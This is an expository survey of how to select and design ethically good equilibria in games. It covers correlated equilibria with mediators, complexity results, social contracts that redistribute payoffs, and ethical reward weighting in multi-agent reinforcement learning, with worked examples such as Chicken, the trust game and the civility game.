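Each row is an equilibrium, because a firm that switches alone gets nothing. Maximizing the sum of the payoffs selects A, maximizing their product selects B, and maximizing the worst-off firm's payoff selects C. Using the product requires a starting point from which to measure gains, which is zero here, but it doesn't require a common scale, because expressing one firm's payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

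*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina, Conitzer and colleagues, 2023) adds a practical argument for selecting an equilibrium this way. If two players follow different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium. A convention of always playing the equilibrium with the highest total makes such mismatches less likely, but the players have to share the objective. If one firm maximizes the sum and the other the product, one adopts A, the other adopts B, and both get nothing.

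### Moves that a player cannot see

In a perfect-information tree without ties, backward induction gives only one solution, so a designer who insists on subgame perfection has nothing to select. Games with hidden information can have several solutions. Theorists represent hidden information by grouping the decision points that a player cannot tell apart into an information set. The player must choose the same action, or use the same probabilities, at every point in the set.

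In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each either yields or dares:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | (6, 6) | (2, 7) |
| Player 1 dares | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

In tree form, player 1 moves first and player 2 moves without seeing her choice, so his two decision points form one information set. If he could see her move, he would yield when she dares and dare when she yields, so she would dare and the game would end at (7, 2). Since he can't, he should dare if the probability that she yielded is above 2/3 and yield if it is below. But that probability depends on her earlier decision, which in turn depends on his, so backward induction can't work out his choice before hers.

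A solution of such a game therefore has to include beliefs. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, every player has a belief about where in the information set she is and does the best she can given that belief. The beliefs also have to be consistent with the strategies. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds such an equilibrium in two-player games. The paper proves that the algorithm works when one player's gain is the other's loss, and its experiments suggest that it also performs well in other games. However, the algorithm selects an equilibrium for its plausibility, not for how well it meets an ethical objective.

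A stricter plausibility requirement can rule out an ethically better equilibrium. In the earlier robbery game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is the robbery, with payoffs (3, 1). But if player 2 plans to fight, player 1 does best to leave him alone, so there is also a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). This equilibrium is the best one for the worst-off player, but a designer who selects it must accept that it depends on a threat player 2 would not carry out.

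### Private advice

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, both players randomize. If the other player yields with probability *p*, yielding has an expected payoff of 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and daring has one of 7*p*. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, where each player gets 14/3, or about 4.67. This equilibrium is better than the other two under all three objectives, even though the players crash one time in nine.

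Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium (1974) allows something better. A mediator, meaning a trusted third party, draws an outcome from a lottery that everyone knows and tells each player privately what to do. Here the mediator picks (6, 6) half the time and each of the unequal outcomes a quarter of the time. Each player gets

½ × 6 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 7 = 5.25

The players can ignore the advice, so we have to check that neither gains by doing so. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so daring gives her 7 and yielding only 6. If she hears "yield", the other player heard "yield" with probability 2/3 and "dare" with probability 1/3. Obeying then gives her an expected 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and daring gives her 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so she gains nothing by disobeying.

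A linear program finds this lottery. Let *a* be the probability of (6, 6), *b* of (2, 7), *c* of (7, 2) and *d* of (0, 0). The program maximizes the total

12*a* + 9*b* + 9*c*

subject to

player 1 hears "yield": 6*a* + 2*b* ≥ 7*a*

player 1 hears "dare": 7*c* ≥ 6*c* + 2*d*

player 2 hears "yield": 6*a* + 2*c* ≥ 7*a*

player 2 hears "dare": 7*b* ≥ 6*b* + 2*d*

*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1

with no probability below zero. The two "yield" constraints together imply that *b* + *c* is at least *a*, so *a* is at most ½. The total is at most 9 + 3*a*, so it can't exceed 10.5, and the lottery above reaches exactly that. It is also the best lottery for the worst-off player and for the product, because no correlated equilibrium can give both players more than 5.25.

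The advice has to be private because a player told to yield would dare if she knew the other had been told the same, getting 7 instead of 6. A public coin toss can only switch the players between Nash equilibria, so it can't raise the total above 28/3 (about 9.33).

### Good equilibria without a mediator

The linear program has one variable for each cell of the table, so it can be solved in polynomial time in the size of the table. Without a mediator, the players randomize independently, so the constraints are no longer linear. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with sufficiently high payoffs. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) strengthened Gilboa and Zemel's results by turning a logical formula into a symmetric game.

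The formula consists of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to its *n* variables satisfies every clause is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. In the game, each player can name a value for one variable, name a clause, or opt out. Players can also name a variable without a value, an option that makes them cover all the variables equally. If both players name values and these are compatible, each gets 1. A player who names a clause gets 2 if the other player's value does not satisfy it, and 2 − *n* if it does.

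Suppose both players choose at random, with equal probability, from the *n* values of an assignment that satisfies the formula. At least one of the values satisfies any given clause, so a player who names a clause instead gets on average at most

(1/*n*)(2 − *n*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × 2 = 1

and gains nothing. If the assignment leaves some clause unsatisfied, a player can name that clause and get 2, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium that always exists is for both players to opt out and get 0.

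A good equilibrium therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. This makes it NP-hard to select the equilibrium that maximizes the sum of the players' payoffs, the payoff of the worst-off player or the product of the payoffs. Even guaranteeing an equilibrium with at least 1 percent of the best possible total is NP-hard, because an algorithm that did so would have to find the good equilibrium whenever one existed.

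### Advice during the game

The linear program for Chicken works on a table, but the table for a game tree can be far too large. On a tree, the mediator also has to decide when to give advice. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced in 2008, the mediator advises each player only when that player reaches a decision. A player who disobeys gets no further advice (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019, *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*).

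*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) works through an example by von Stengel and Forges that shows why the timing matters. A job applicant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only she knows which. She sends the company an eager or a generic letter, and the company hires or rejects her after reading it. The payoffs, with the applicant's first, are (4, 10) if the company hires a strong applicant, (6, 0) if it hires a weak one, and (0, 6) if it rejects her.

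If the mediator gives out complete plans at the start, the applicant's plan includes the letter she should send if she is strong. A weak applicant can copy it, so the company learns nothing from the letter and rejects everyone, and their payoffs total 6. If the mediator waits, it can choose at random which kind of letter the company will accept, and reveal the choice only to a strong applicant. A weak applicant then has to guess, and she gets the job half the time. An accepted letter comes from a strong applicant with probability 2/3, so hiring is worth 20/3 to the company, more than the 6 it gets from rejecting. On average the applicant gets 3.5 and the company 6.5, for a total of 10.

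The average total in this game can't exceed 10, but other equilibria also reach 10, so maximizing the sum doesn't determine which one to use. The worst-off objective selects an equilibrium in which weak applicants get the job two-thirds of the time, which gives the applicant 4 and the company 6. The company is then only just willing to follow the advice. Under this ethical objective, the mediator therefore places as many weak applicants as the company will tolerate, which few people would want from an honest adviser.

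### Hidden chance and a forgetful mediator

Von Stengel and Forges showed that an algorithm can find the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020) extends this result to games in which both players see every chance move, such as a public roll of the dice. The method assigns probabilities to pairs of partial plans, one for each player, and requires that they add up correctly at each decision. When chance moves are hidden, probabilities can pass these local checks without corresponding to any lottery over complete plans.

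In general, selection is NP-hard if chance moves are hidden or if there are more than two players. *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (2023) outlines the proof by von Stengel and Forges, which turns a formula into a tree where chance moves first, then player 1, then player 2. A simple game of this form works as follows:

1. Chance picks a clause and shows it to player 1.
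2. Player 1 points to one of the variables in the clause.
3. Player 2 learns the variable but not the clause, and says "true" or "false".
4. Both players get 1 if this value satisfies the clause, and 0 otherwise.

Player 2's plan must give each variable the same value whichever clause chance picks. The players can win every time only if one assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast algorithm for finding the best equilibrium would also solve satisfiability quickly. The players want exactly the same thing, so selfishness doesn't cause this difficulty.

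A mediator with a memory makes the problem easy. Player 1 reports the clause, and the mediator tells player 2 which value satisfies it. The mediator can say "true" for one clause and "false" for another, even if both involve the same variable. So the players always win if each clause can be satisfied on its own, without anyone having to find an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2022) add a mediator to the game tree as another player who gathers reports, remembers them and gives advice. They show that it is enough to consider equilibria in which the players report honestly and follow the advice, so the only unknown is the mediator's strategy. Because the mediator remembers everything, linear constraints can describe all its possible strategies. Further linear constraints ensure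 that no single player gains by lying or disobeying. The tree stays small because equilibrium only requires considering deviations by one player at a time. The resulting linear program has polynomial size for any number of players, even with hidden chance moves.

In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, by contrast, the mediator may use only what it knows about the player it is currently advising, so it must forget what it has learned about the others. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difficulty of selecting the best equilibrium to this forgetting. A designer who builds a mediator in software has little reason to make it forget, and they argue that many applications should use a mediator with memory.

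But players may lie to a mediator who relies on their reports. In the job game, a weak applicant could claim to be strong and receive the same advice as a strong one. The company would then reject everyone again, and the total would fall from 10 to 6. If applicants can stay silent but cannot lie, for example because they have to show a certificate, the total is 10. Zhang and Sandholm's program is also much smaller in this case, since its size is almost proportional to the tree's size.

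The possibility of lying can lower the players' total payoff even when the mediator chooses the best possible rule. *The power of mediators* (2025) describes a two-player game in which player 2 should act differently depending on something only player 1 knows. Player 1's incentives prevent the mediator from basing its advice on her report, so the best equilibrium reaches only about four-fifths of the highest possible total payoff.

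The best equilibrium is harder to compute when the mediator gives out complete plans at the start. Cheval and colleagues prove that, with many players and chance moves, deciding whether such an equilibrium reaches a given total is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The best lottery may have to cover exponentially many combinations of plans. The same question is probably easier for Nash equilibria, although it is harder for them in games written as tables. An earlier version of the report claimed the same hardness for games without chance moves, but Cheval and colleagues withdrew the claim after finding a gap in the argument.

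### Larger games

Polynomial time can still be too slow for a tree with a million nodes. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the linear program with a contest between two learning algorithms. One plays the mediator and tries to score well on the objective. The other plays a deviator, who looks for a player who could gain by lying or disobeying. The mediator's score is

value of the objective − λ × (what the players could gain by deviating)

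If the penalty λ is large enough, the mediator's best strategy in this contest is also the best equilibrium of the original game. One player's gain in the contest is the other's loss, so the learning methods that produced superhuman poker programs can be used here.

Experiments compared the learning method with a linear program on 23 versions of standard games, with a one-hour limit per run and a tolerance of 1 percent of the payoff range. In a version of Battleship with 1.4 million nodes, the learning method found a near-optimal extensive-form correlated equilibrium in less than 11 minutes, while the linear program did not finish within the hour. Learning was often, but not always, more than ten times as fast, and its reported times are the best among several settings of the algorithm. In a ridesharing game with only 6,238 nodes, neither method could find the best correlated equilibrium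 within an hour. Learning took four seconds when the mediator remembered reports, and a hundredth of a second when the players also could not lie. These results fit the theory that the problem is hard because the mediator forgets.

The same paper uses the method to design auctions that maximize the seller's revenue. In one, the mechanism gives an item away for free 8 percent of the time, which encourages bidders to spend their budgets earlier. The algorithm works the same way whether the objective is a seller's revenue or the welfare of the poorest player, so anything ethical about the procedure comes from the objective the designer chooses.

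Games with very many players may be too large to write down as a tree or table. For many-player games that have a short description, *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that a mediator can't efficiently find an equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. This holds even for coarse correlated equilibria, where players must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. Finding an equilibrium that is better for the worst-off player is similarly hard.

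Agents may also not know the payoffs, and there may be nobody to compute a solution for them. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) presents a way for agents to find a good equilibrium themselves. They try strategies at random, and after each trial every agent broadcasts a single bit, "content" or "discontent". An agent broadcasts "discontent" if it could do noticeably better by switching strategies. Otherwise it broadcasts "content" with a probability that rises with its payoff. At the end, each agent commits to the strategy it used most often when all the agents broadcast "content".

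The formula for the probability that an agent signals "content" determines the ethical objective. To maximize the product of the payoffs, each firm in the standards game could signal "content" with probability equal to its payoff divided by 12. Both are then content at A with probability 12/144, at B with 32/144 and at C with 25/144, so they settle on B. Another formula makes the combined probability depend on the sum of the payoffs. The researchers prove that the expected loss compared with the best equilibrium grows at most logarithmically over time, apart from small errors caused by exploration. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) extends the method to simple repeated games in which agents can reach only their current neighbors over unreliable links.

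This method needs no mediator, but the agents must still trust each other to signal as it prescribes. If the second firm signaled "content" only at A, both firms would settle on A, and the second firm would get 12 instead of 8. The method also tries combinations of strategies at random, and 20 agents with two options each already have more than a million.

### Where there is nothing good to select

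Every Nash equilibrium of the small trust game ends at (100, 0), so all three objectives select that outcome. A mediator doesn't help, since player 2 does best to keep any money he receives whatever the mediator advises, and player 1 knows this. Even a coarse correlated equilibrium can't produce trust, because player 2 would gain by opting out at the start and keeping everything.

A designer could relax the requirement slightly, as Kiremitci and colleagues do, by giving each agent a tolerance for how much it may fall short of its best response. If player 2 tolerates a loss of $100 and player 1 tolerates none, player 2 can acceptably return $100 of the $300, and all three objectives select (100, 200). If player 2 tolerates a loss of $200, (200, 100) is acceptable too, and all three objectives rank the two outcomes equally. But a player who knowingly gives up $100 is no longer purely selfish,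 and the tolerance serves the same purpose as the cap in limited trust.

Where good equilibria do exist, the players still need a mediator they can trust to draw from the announced lottery, keep its advice private and use the reports only as agreed. Zhang and Sandholm assume that the mediator commits to its strategy in advance, so the players don't have to consider whether it would gain by cheating. In Chicken, a mediator who secretly favored player 1 could always tell her to dare and player 2 to yield. Player 2 would see nothing wrong in a single game, since an honest mediator would also tell him to yield three times out of four, but he would get 2 instead of an average of 5.25.

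Zhang and Sandholm also consider mediators who can pay the players. A mediator who promised player 2 a little more than $200 for returning $200 would make trust an equilibrium of the small trust game, but only by changing player 2's payoffs.

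## Changing the game so that self-interested play is ethical

A designer can also leave the players selfish and compute new payoffs under which selfish play leads to the ethical outcome. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing people for the costs their choices impose on others, and later researchers applied his idea to road traffic.

*Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games* (Davoust and Rovatsos, 2020) gives a reason to prefer changing the game to building ethics into the agent, as the trust procedure does. An agent's programmer can make it ethical or selfish, and a selfish agent may earn its owner more, so building in ethics only moves the moral dilemma from the agent to its programmer. But taxes and tolls need an authority that can impose them, so Davoust and Rovatsos look for changes to the game that selfish players would accept voluntarily.

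### A contract that every player would accept

A social contract, in their sense, keeps the players and their options but changes the payoffs so that three conditions hold:

1. Selfish players reach an outcome that is as good, by the chosen moral objective, as the best outcome of the original game.
2. No outcome pays out more in total than before, so the contract needs no outside money.
3. No player expects less from the new game than from the old one.

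The third condition makes sense only if the players agree on how the original game would be played. Davoust and Rovatsos assume everyone knows a fixed procedure, such as backward induction, that returns a single way of playing each game. They also assume payoffs are money, or something else that players can give each other.

If the moral objective is the total payoff, they prove that every game has such a contract. The best total is at least as large as the total that selfish players would reach, so there is never a shortfall and usually a surplus to share. The proof builds the contract from

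surplus = best total − total in the selfish solution

new payoff at the best outcome = payoff in the selfish solution + surplus ÷ number of players

new payoff elsewhere = new payoff at the best outcome × (total there ÷ best total)

In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, selfish players get 1 each, and the best total is 8. The surplus is 6, so each player gets 1 + 3 = 4 when both cooperate. If only one defects, the total is 6, and each gets 4 × 6/8 = 3:

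| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 each | defector 6, cooperator 0 | 1 each |
| After | 4 each | 3 each | 1 each |

Under the contract, a player who defects while the other cooperates must pay the cooperator 3. Cooperating is then better for each player whatever the other does, so nobody pays the fine.

The construction gives each player a fixed share of the total, so everyone wants the total to be as large as possible. This does not always make the best outcome dominant, as Davoust and Rovatsos claim it does, because a player's best choice can still depend on what the others do. The two firms choosing between standards A, B and C, for example, get nothing if they choose differently. If they would otherwise settle on C, the contract pays each firm 6.5 when both adopt A, 6 when both adopt B and 5 when both adopt C. Both firms now prefer A, but a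 firm that expects the other to adopt C should still adopt C.

The theorem still holds after a small repair. The contract can add a fine of 7 for any firm that doesn't adopt A, whatever the other firm does. Adopting A is then the best choice in every case. The fine satisfies the second condition because that condition allows a contract to destroy money, and two firms that adopt A never pay the fine.

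In the small trust game, the selfish solution is (100, 0) and the best total is $300, so the surplus is $200 and the contract pays (200, 100). All four leaves after a gift of $100 have the same total, so player 2 gets $100 whatever he returns. For example, if he keeps all $300, the contract transfers $200 from him to player 1. A tiny deduction at the other three leaves makes him prefer to return $200. Player 1 gets less if she gives $50 or nothing, so she gives all $100.

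The equal split is only one possibility. Any division from (100, 200) to (300, 0) leaves both players at least as well off as the selfish solution. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that the players bargain over the surplus and fall back on the selfish solution if they fail to agree.

Bargaining may fail if the players disagree about what would happen without a contract. In Chicken, each driver might expect to dare while the other yields, for a payoff of 7. Together they would then demand at least 14 to sign, but the highest possible total is 12. Davoust and Rovatsos note that software agents could avoid such disagreements by showing each other their programs. Players who dislike uncertainty are easier to satisfy because the contract offers them a safe result.

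### Objectives other than the total

The positive result depends on the moral objective. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that if an objective ever ranks one list of payoffs above another with a larger total, some games have no contract for that objective.

Suppose player 1 alone chooses between (9, 1) and (4, 4), and the objective is the payoff of the worst-off player. A selfish player 1 chooses (9, 1), but (4, 4) is better by the objective. A contract can give the two players at most 10 in total. Player 1 won't sign for less than 9 and player 2 won't sign for less than 1, so any contract they both sign leaves the payoffs at (9, 1). In the general proof, too, the selfish outcome already has the highest total, so helping one player means taking from another, who would then refuse to sign.

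When the selfish outcome does not have the highest total, a weaker contract usually exists because the players can direct the surplus to whoever needs it most, but the improvement may be tiny. If the example had a third option of (9.1, 0.8), player 1 would choose it, and the surplus would be only 0.1 because the best total is still 10. The contract could then raise the worst-off player's payoff from 0.8 to 0.9, although another outcome would give that player 4. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that the achievable share of the possible improvement can be arbitrarily small.

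Requiring consent therefore protects whatever advantage a player already has. In the earlier robbery game, player 1's threat leads to (3, 1), while the peaceful outcome is (2, 2), and both have a total of 4. The robber would refuse any contract that gives her less than 3, so no contract can bring about the peaceful outcome. The trust procedure has the same limitation.

### Moral dilemmas for agents that learn

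Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, drop the requirement of consent. They study agents that learn by trial and error, and add moral rewards and penalties to the feedback the agents learn from.

Their setting is a Markov game, which consists of

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions for each agent
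- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions
- a reward for each agent after every step.

Unlike a game tree, a Markov game can return to a state it has been in before, so a short description can cover very long play. A policy gives an agent's action in each state, or its probabilities if the agent randomizes. The agent tries to maximize its expected discounted reward

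*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards in order, and the discount factor *γ*, usually below 1, makes later rewards count less. In a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game, policies take the place of strategies.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues represent a moral value with norms and an evaluation function. The norms require or forbid certain actions under certain conditions and penalize violations. The evaluation function rewards praiseworthy actions that aren't obligatory. An agent's policy is ethically aligned if it never violates a norm and earns as much praise as possible. A sequential moral dilemma is a Markov game in which all agents could follow ethically aligned policies, but in at least one Nash equilibrium some agent doesn't. The researchers count the dilemma as solved when the agents learn an ethical equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium where every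 policy is ethically aligned.

### The civility game

Their test case has two agents that cross a small grid to reach their goals, with a piece of garbage in the way of one of them. An agent can push the garbage aside, even at the other agent, or take it to a wastebasket. It gets 20 for reaching its goal, loses 1 for every step elsewhere and loses 3 when garbage hits it. With a discount factor of 0.7, the average payoffs are:

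| | Right agent is civil | Right agent is uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent is civil | (5.30, 5.30) | (4.37, 6.38) |
| Left agent is uncivil | (6.38, 4.37) | (5.45, 5.45) |

Each agent's payoff is 1.08 higher if it is uncivil, whatever the other agent does. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both agents do slightly better when both are uncivil. The uncivil equilibrium has the highest total payoff in the table, 10.90, compared with 10.60 when both are civil. A social contract of the kind Davoust and Rovatsos propose would therefore leave the agents throwing garbage, and neither would voluntarily accept a rule requiring civility. A clean street benefits people whose payoffs the game does not include.

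Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose the penalties and rewards so that, for each agent, the worst result of behaving ethically is better than the best result of behaving unethically. In this table, the incentives have to close the 2.01 gap between 4.37 and 6.38. This test is stricter than necessary, since a shift of just over 1.08 would make civility the better policy against either kind of partner. But it lets the designer check only one inequality per agent, though finding its two sides can take a lot of computation in a large game. The researchers set a penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in the wastebasket.

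The agents then learned with Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of how good each action seems in each state and corrects the entry after every step. The researchers compared three versions of the game, with 300 runs of 4,000 episodes for each:

| Incentives | Average time to goal | An agent gets hurt | Garbage ends up at the side | Garbage ends up in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
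| none | 3.68 steps | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| penalty only | 4.05 steps | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| penalty and reward | 4.08 steps | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone ended the violence and accounted for almost all of the lost time. But it gave the agents no reason to prefer the basket to the side of the street, so they used both equally often. Adding the reward made them fully civil and slowed them by another 0.03 steps. These results confirm that the incentives work in a very small game where the designer already knows which behavior is good.

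### How heavily an ethical reward must weigh

The choice of 10 in that experiment was partly arbitrary, and many other values would have worked. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute the threshold exactly, for one learning agent. They keep the agent's own reward separate from the ethical one and look for a weight *w* such that every policy that maximizes

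own reward + *w* × ethical reward

is as ethical as possible and, among the policies that are, best for the agent itself.

They prove that such a weight exists whenever ethical behavior is possible. A finite Markov game with one learner has finitely many policies that don't randomize. Each unethical one scores lower on the ethical reward than an ethical policy does, so a large enough weight makes it the worse choice. The largest of the weights needed for these unethical policies rules them all out.

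In the single-agent version of the civility game, where the other agent's behavior is fixed, three policies matter. Their values, seen from the starting state, are:

| Policy | Own reward | Ethical reward | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 4.67 − 10*w* |
| push it aside harmlessly | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 |
| take it to the basket | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4*w* |

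Throwing is best until *w* reaches 0.24, where 4.67 − 10*w* falls to 2.27. Using the basket overtakes pushing the garbage aside at

*w* = (2.27 − 0.59) ÷ 2.4 = 0.7

so any weight above 0.7 makes civility the only best policy. The basket policy scores only 2.4, although the reward is 10, because the reward comes later and the agent discounts it.

Each policy's combined value, plotted against the weight *w*, is a straight line. The algorithm finds the lines that are highest for some weight, picks out those of ethical policies and computes the weights at which they rise above the others. Finding the highest lines takes most of the computation, about *n* log *n* times as much as solving the game once for a single reward, where *n* is the number of policies that are best for some weight. In the example *n* is 3, but it can be far larger in other games.

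The guarantee covers the best policy under the combined reward, so the agent still has to find that policy. It also takes the ethical reward as given, so a carefully computed weight does not help if that reward favors the wrong actions. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers add ethics as an extra reward or a constraint, and argues that they should now concentrate on how to represent ethics in this form.

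### Several learners at once

When several agents learn at once, each agent's best policy may depend on what the others learn. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, therefore consider only games in which every agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do, and best for the agent itself among its ethical policies. They prove that in such games a large enough common weight makes ethical behavior dominant.

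The algorithm first computes each agent's ethical policy separately, since none depends on the others. It then holds all agents but one to their ethical policies, runs the single-agent method for the remaining one, and repeats this for each agent. It gives every agent the largest weight it finds. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of agents, not with the number of combinations of their policies. This shortcut is valid only if an agent needs at least as strong an incentive when its partners behave ethically as it would with any other partners. The researchers have in mind cases like a rescue, where one helper is enough and the others are tempted to leave the job to her.

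Their example is a game in which two agents gather apples and each needs 10 to survive. One is more efficient and wins every apple that both reach at the same time. Agents can put apples into a donation box or take them out. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple and −1 for taking one without needing it. A donation costs the donor 1, so the weight has to exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, before a donation pays for itself immediately. The computed weights were higher:

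| Box holds | Weight | Both agents survive | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ethical reward | none | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 apple | 2.2 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 5 apples | 2.6 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 15 apples | 1.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The Gini index is 0 when both agents have the same number of apples and 1 when one agent has them all. Each row summarizes 50 test simulations. Some versions of this game would have had more than 5 million states, even on a grid of 12 cells, so the researchers let the agents distinguish only between no apples, too few, just enough and a surplus. This reduced the number of states to 18,432.

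In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) give up the guarantee so that they can handle larger games. Their agents learn with neural networks and see only part of a grid of up to 512 cells. The method first trains the agents with a weight of 10 to see what ethical behavior looks like. It then starts again from zero and raises the weight until the agents behave as ethically as they did at 10. In the worst case it has to solve a new game for every small increase, but in both experiments the first increase was enough. The weight was 2.8 with three agents and 2.6 with five. The share of simulations in which every agent survived rose from 0 to 100 percent.

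Mayoral Macau and colleagues argue that the weight should be small because rewards may cost money, a designer should interfere as little as possible, and very large rewards make neural networks learn badly and may lead agents to neglect their own tasks.

More recent work relies less on a single weight. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) describes a method that learns a model of the game, then computes an equilibrium for any set of weights a user chooses. A designer could then compare several sets of weights without retraining the agents for each one. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the ethical objectives separate and considers all the Pareto-optimal trade-offs between them. This shows where the objectives conflict, but someone still has to choose a trade-off before the agent can act.

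### A fine in the small trust game

Suppose a designer wants player 2 to return $200 after a gift of $100. Returning $200 leaves him with $100, and keeping everything leaves him with $300. A fine *F* on keeping everything removes the temptation if

300 − *F* < 100

so the fine has to exceed $200. In whole dollars, the smallest such fine is $201.

But no fine on keeping everything, however large, is enough to make returning $200 his best reply, because he can return $100 instead and keep $200. There must also be a fine of more than $100 for returning $100. With fines of $201 and $101, returning $0, $100, $200 or $300 leaves him with $99, $99, $100 or $0, respectively. He therefore returns $200, player 1 gives everything, and backward induction ends at (200, 100) with nobody paying a fine.

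If the designer had fined only the worst betrayal, player 2 would return $100. Player 1 would then only break even, so she would have no selfish reason to trust him. This loophole is easy to see with four options. In a larger game, the designer has to check every way of falling short of ethical play, a task that the algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues automates.

The fine has to be larger if player 2 isn't always caught. If he pays it only half the time, keeping everything is worth 300 − *F*/2 to him on average, so the fine has to exceed $400. A reward like the one a mediator could promise would also work, but someone would have to pay it every time.

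A selfish player 2 would agree to these fines in advance because they raise his payoff from $0 to $100. He would no longer agree once he held the $300, so he has to commit before player 1 moves.

### Who may change the payoffs

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that a designer controls the rewards and that someone else has already specified what is ethical. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) applies the method to a chat agent that surveys users and should get as much information as it can while staying respectful. The agent's developer clearly controls its rewards, just as a developer can fine-tune a language model with moral rewards.

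How this would work is less clear when the agents belong to different owners. The 2023 paper argues for designing the environment because owners choose their agents' learning methods and may ignore ethical goals. But an owner who can choose the learning method can probably also delete a reward that exists only as a number in a training program. To influence such an agent, a platform, regulator or court has to tie the incentive to something the owner cares about, such as money or access to a market.

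Davoust and Rovatsos base the authority on consent instead, and suggest that purely technical mechanisms could enforce short agreements between software agents. This avoids the need for a ruler, but requires consent only from the players. Two firms could form a cartel by signing a contract that fines whichever of them cuts its prices. The contract would meet all three conditions, because the firms' total profit would rise, no outside money would be necessary, and both firms would prefer the new game. Including the customers as players would change the result, but the definition does not specify who counts as a player.

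### Games that nobody has redesigned

An agent may also meet a game in which nobody has changed the payoffs. If the agent is selfish and was only responding to fines, it keeps the $300 when there is no fine.

An agent trained with ethical rewards may keep its habits for a while without them. In the civility game, an agent that has stopped learning would keep using the wastebasket after the ethical rewards ended. If it kept learning, it would eventually learn that throwing the garbage earns a higher reward. In a new game, a Q-learning agent has no table entries to use. A neural network would produce some behavior, but the proof doesn't cover it.

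A designer also cannot solve the problem by choosing one very large weight, because no finite weight works for every game. The three versions of the apple game needed different weights even though they differed only in the size of the donation box. In the small trust game, the necessary fines grow in proportion to the stakes, which have no upper limit. If player 1 has $10,000 instead of $100, player 2 gains $20,000 more by keeping everything than by making the intended repayment, and a fine of $201 is too small to change player 2's choice.

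The agent could instead compute a contract itself whenever it meets a new game, and propose it to the other player. Davoust and Rovatsos's construction is mechanical enough for an agent to follow, provided that it knows everyone's payoffs and someone can enforce the contract. Without enforcement, the agent could still act as if the fines were real, but it would give up $200, and its owner would again have to choose between an ethical agent and a more profitable one.

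## Moral facts that a game tree does not record

All the algorithms described so far start from a game that specifies who moves, what they know and what everyone gets. People also care about facts that appear nowhere in this description. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a runaway train. It is about to kill player 2, who is standing on the track, unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill player 3. If a death counts as −1, the tree has two leaves:

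let the train run: (0, −1, 0)

divert the train: (0, 0, −1)

If players 2 and 3 swap names, the result is the same tree with its branches in the opposite order. An algorithm that treats the players alike therefore has no basis for ranking one branch above the other. At both leaves, the total payoff and the worst-off player's payoff are −1. The labels "let" and "divert" don't break the tie, because branch labels are not formally part of the game. An algorithm may still return the first branch, but only because someone entered it first.

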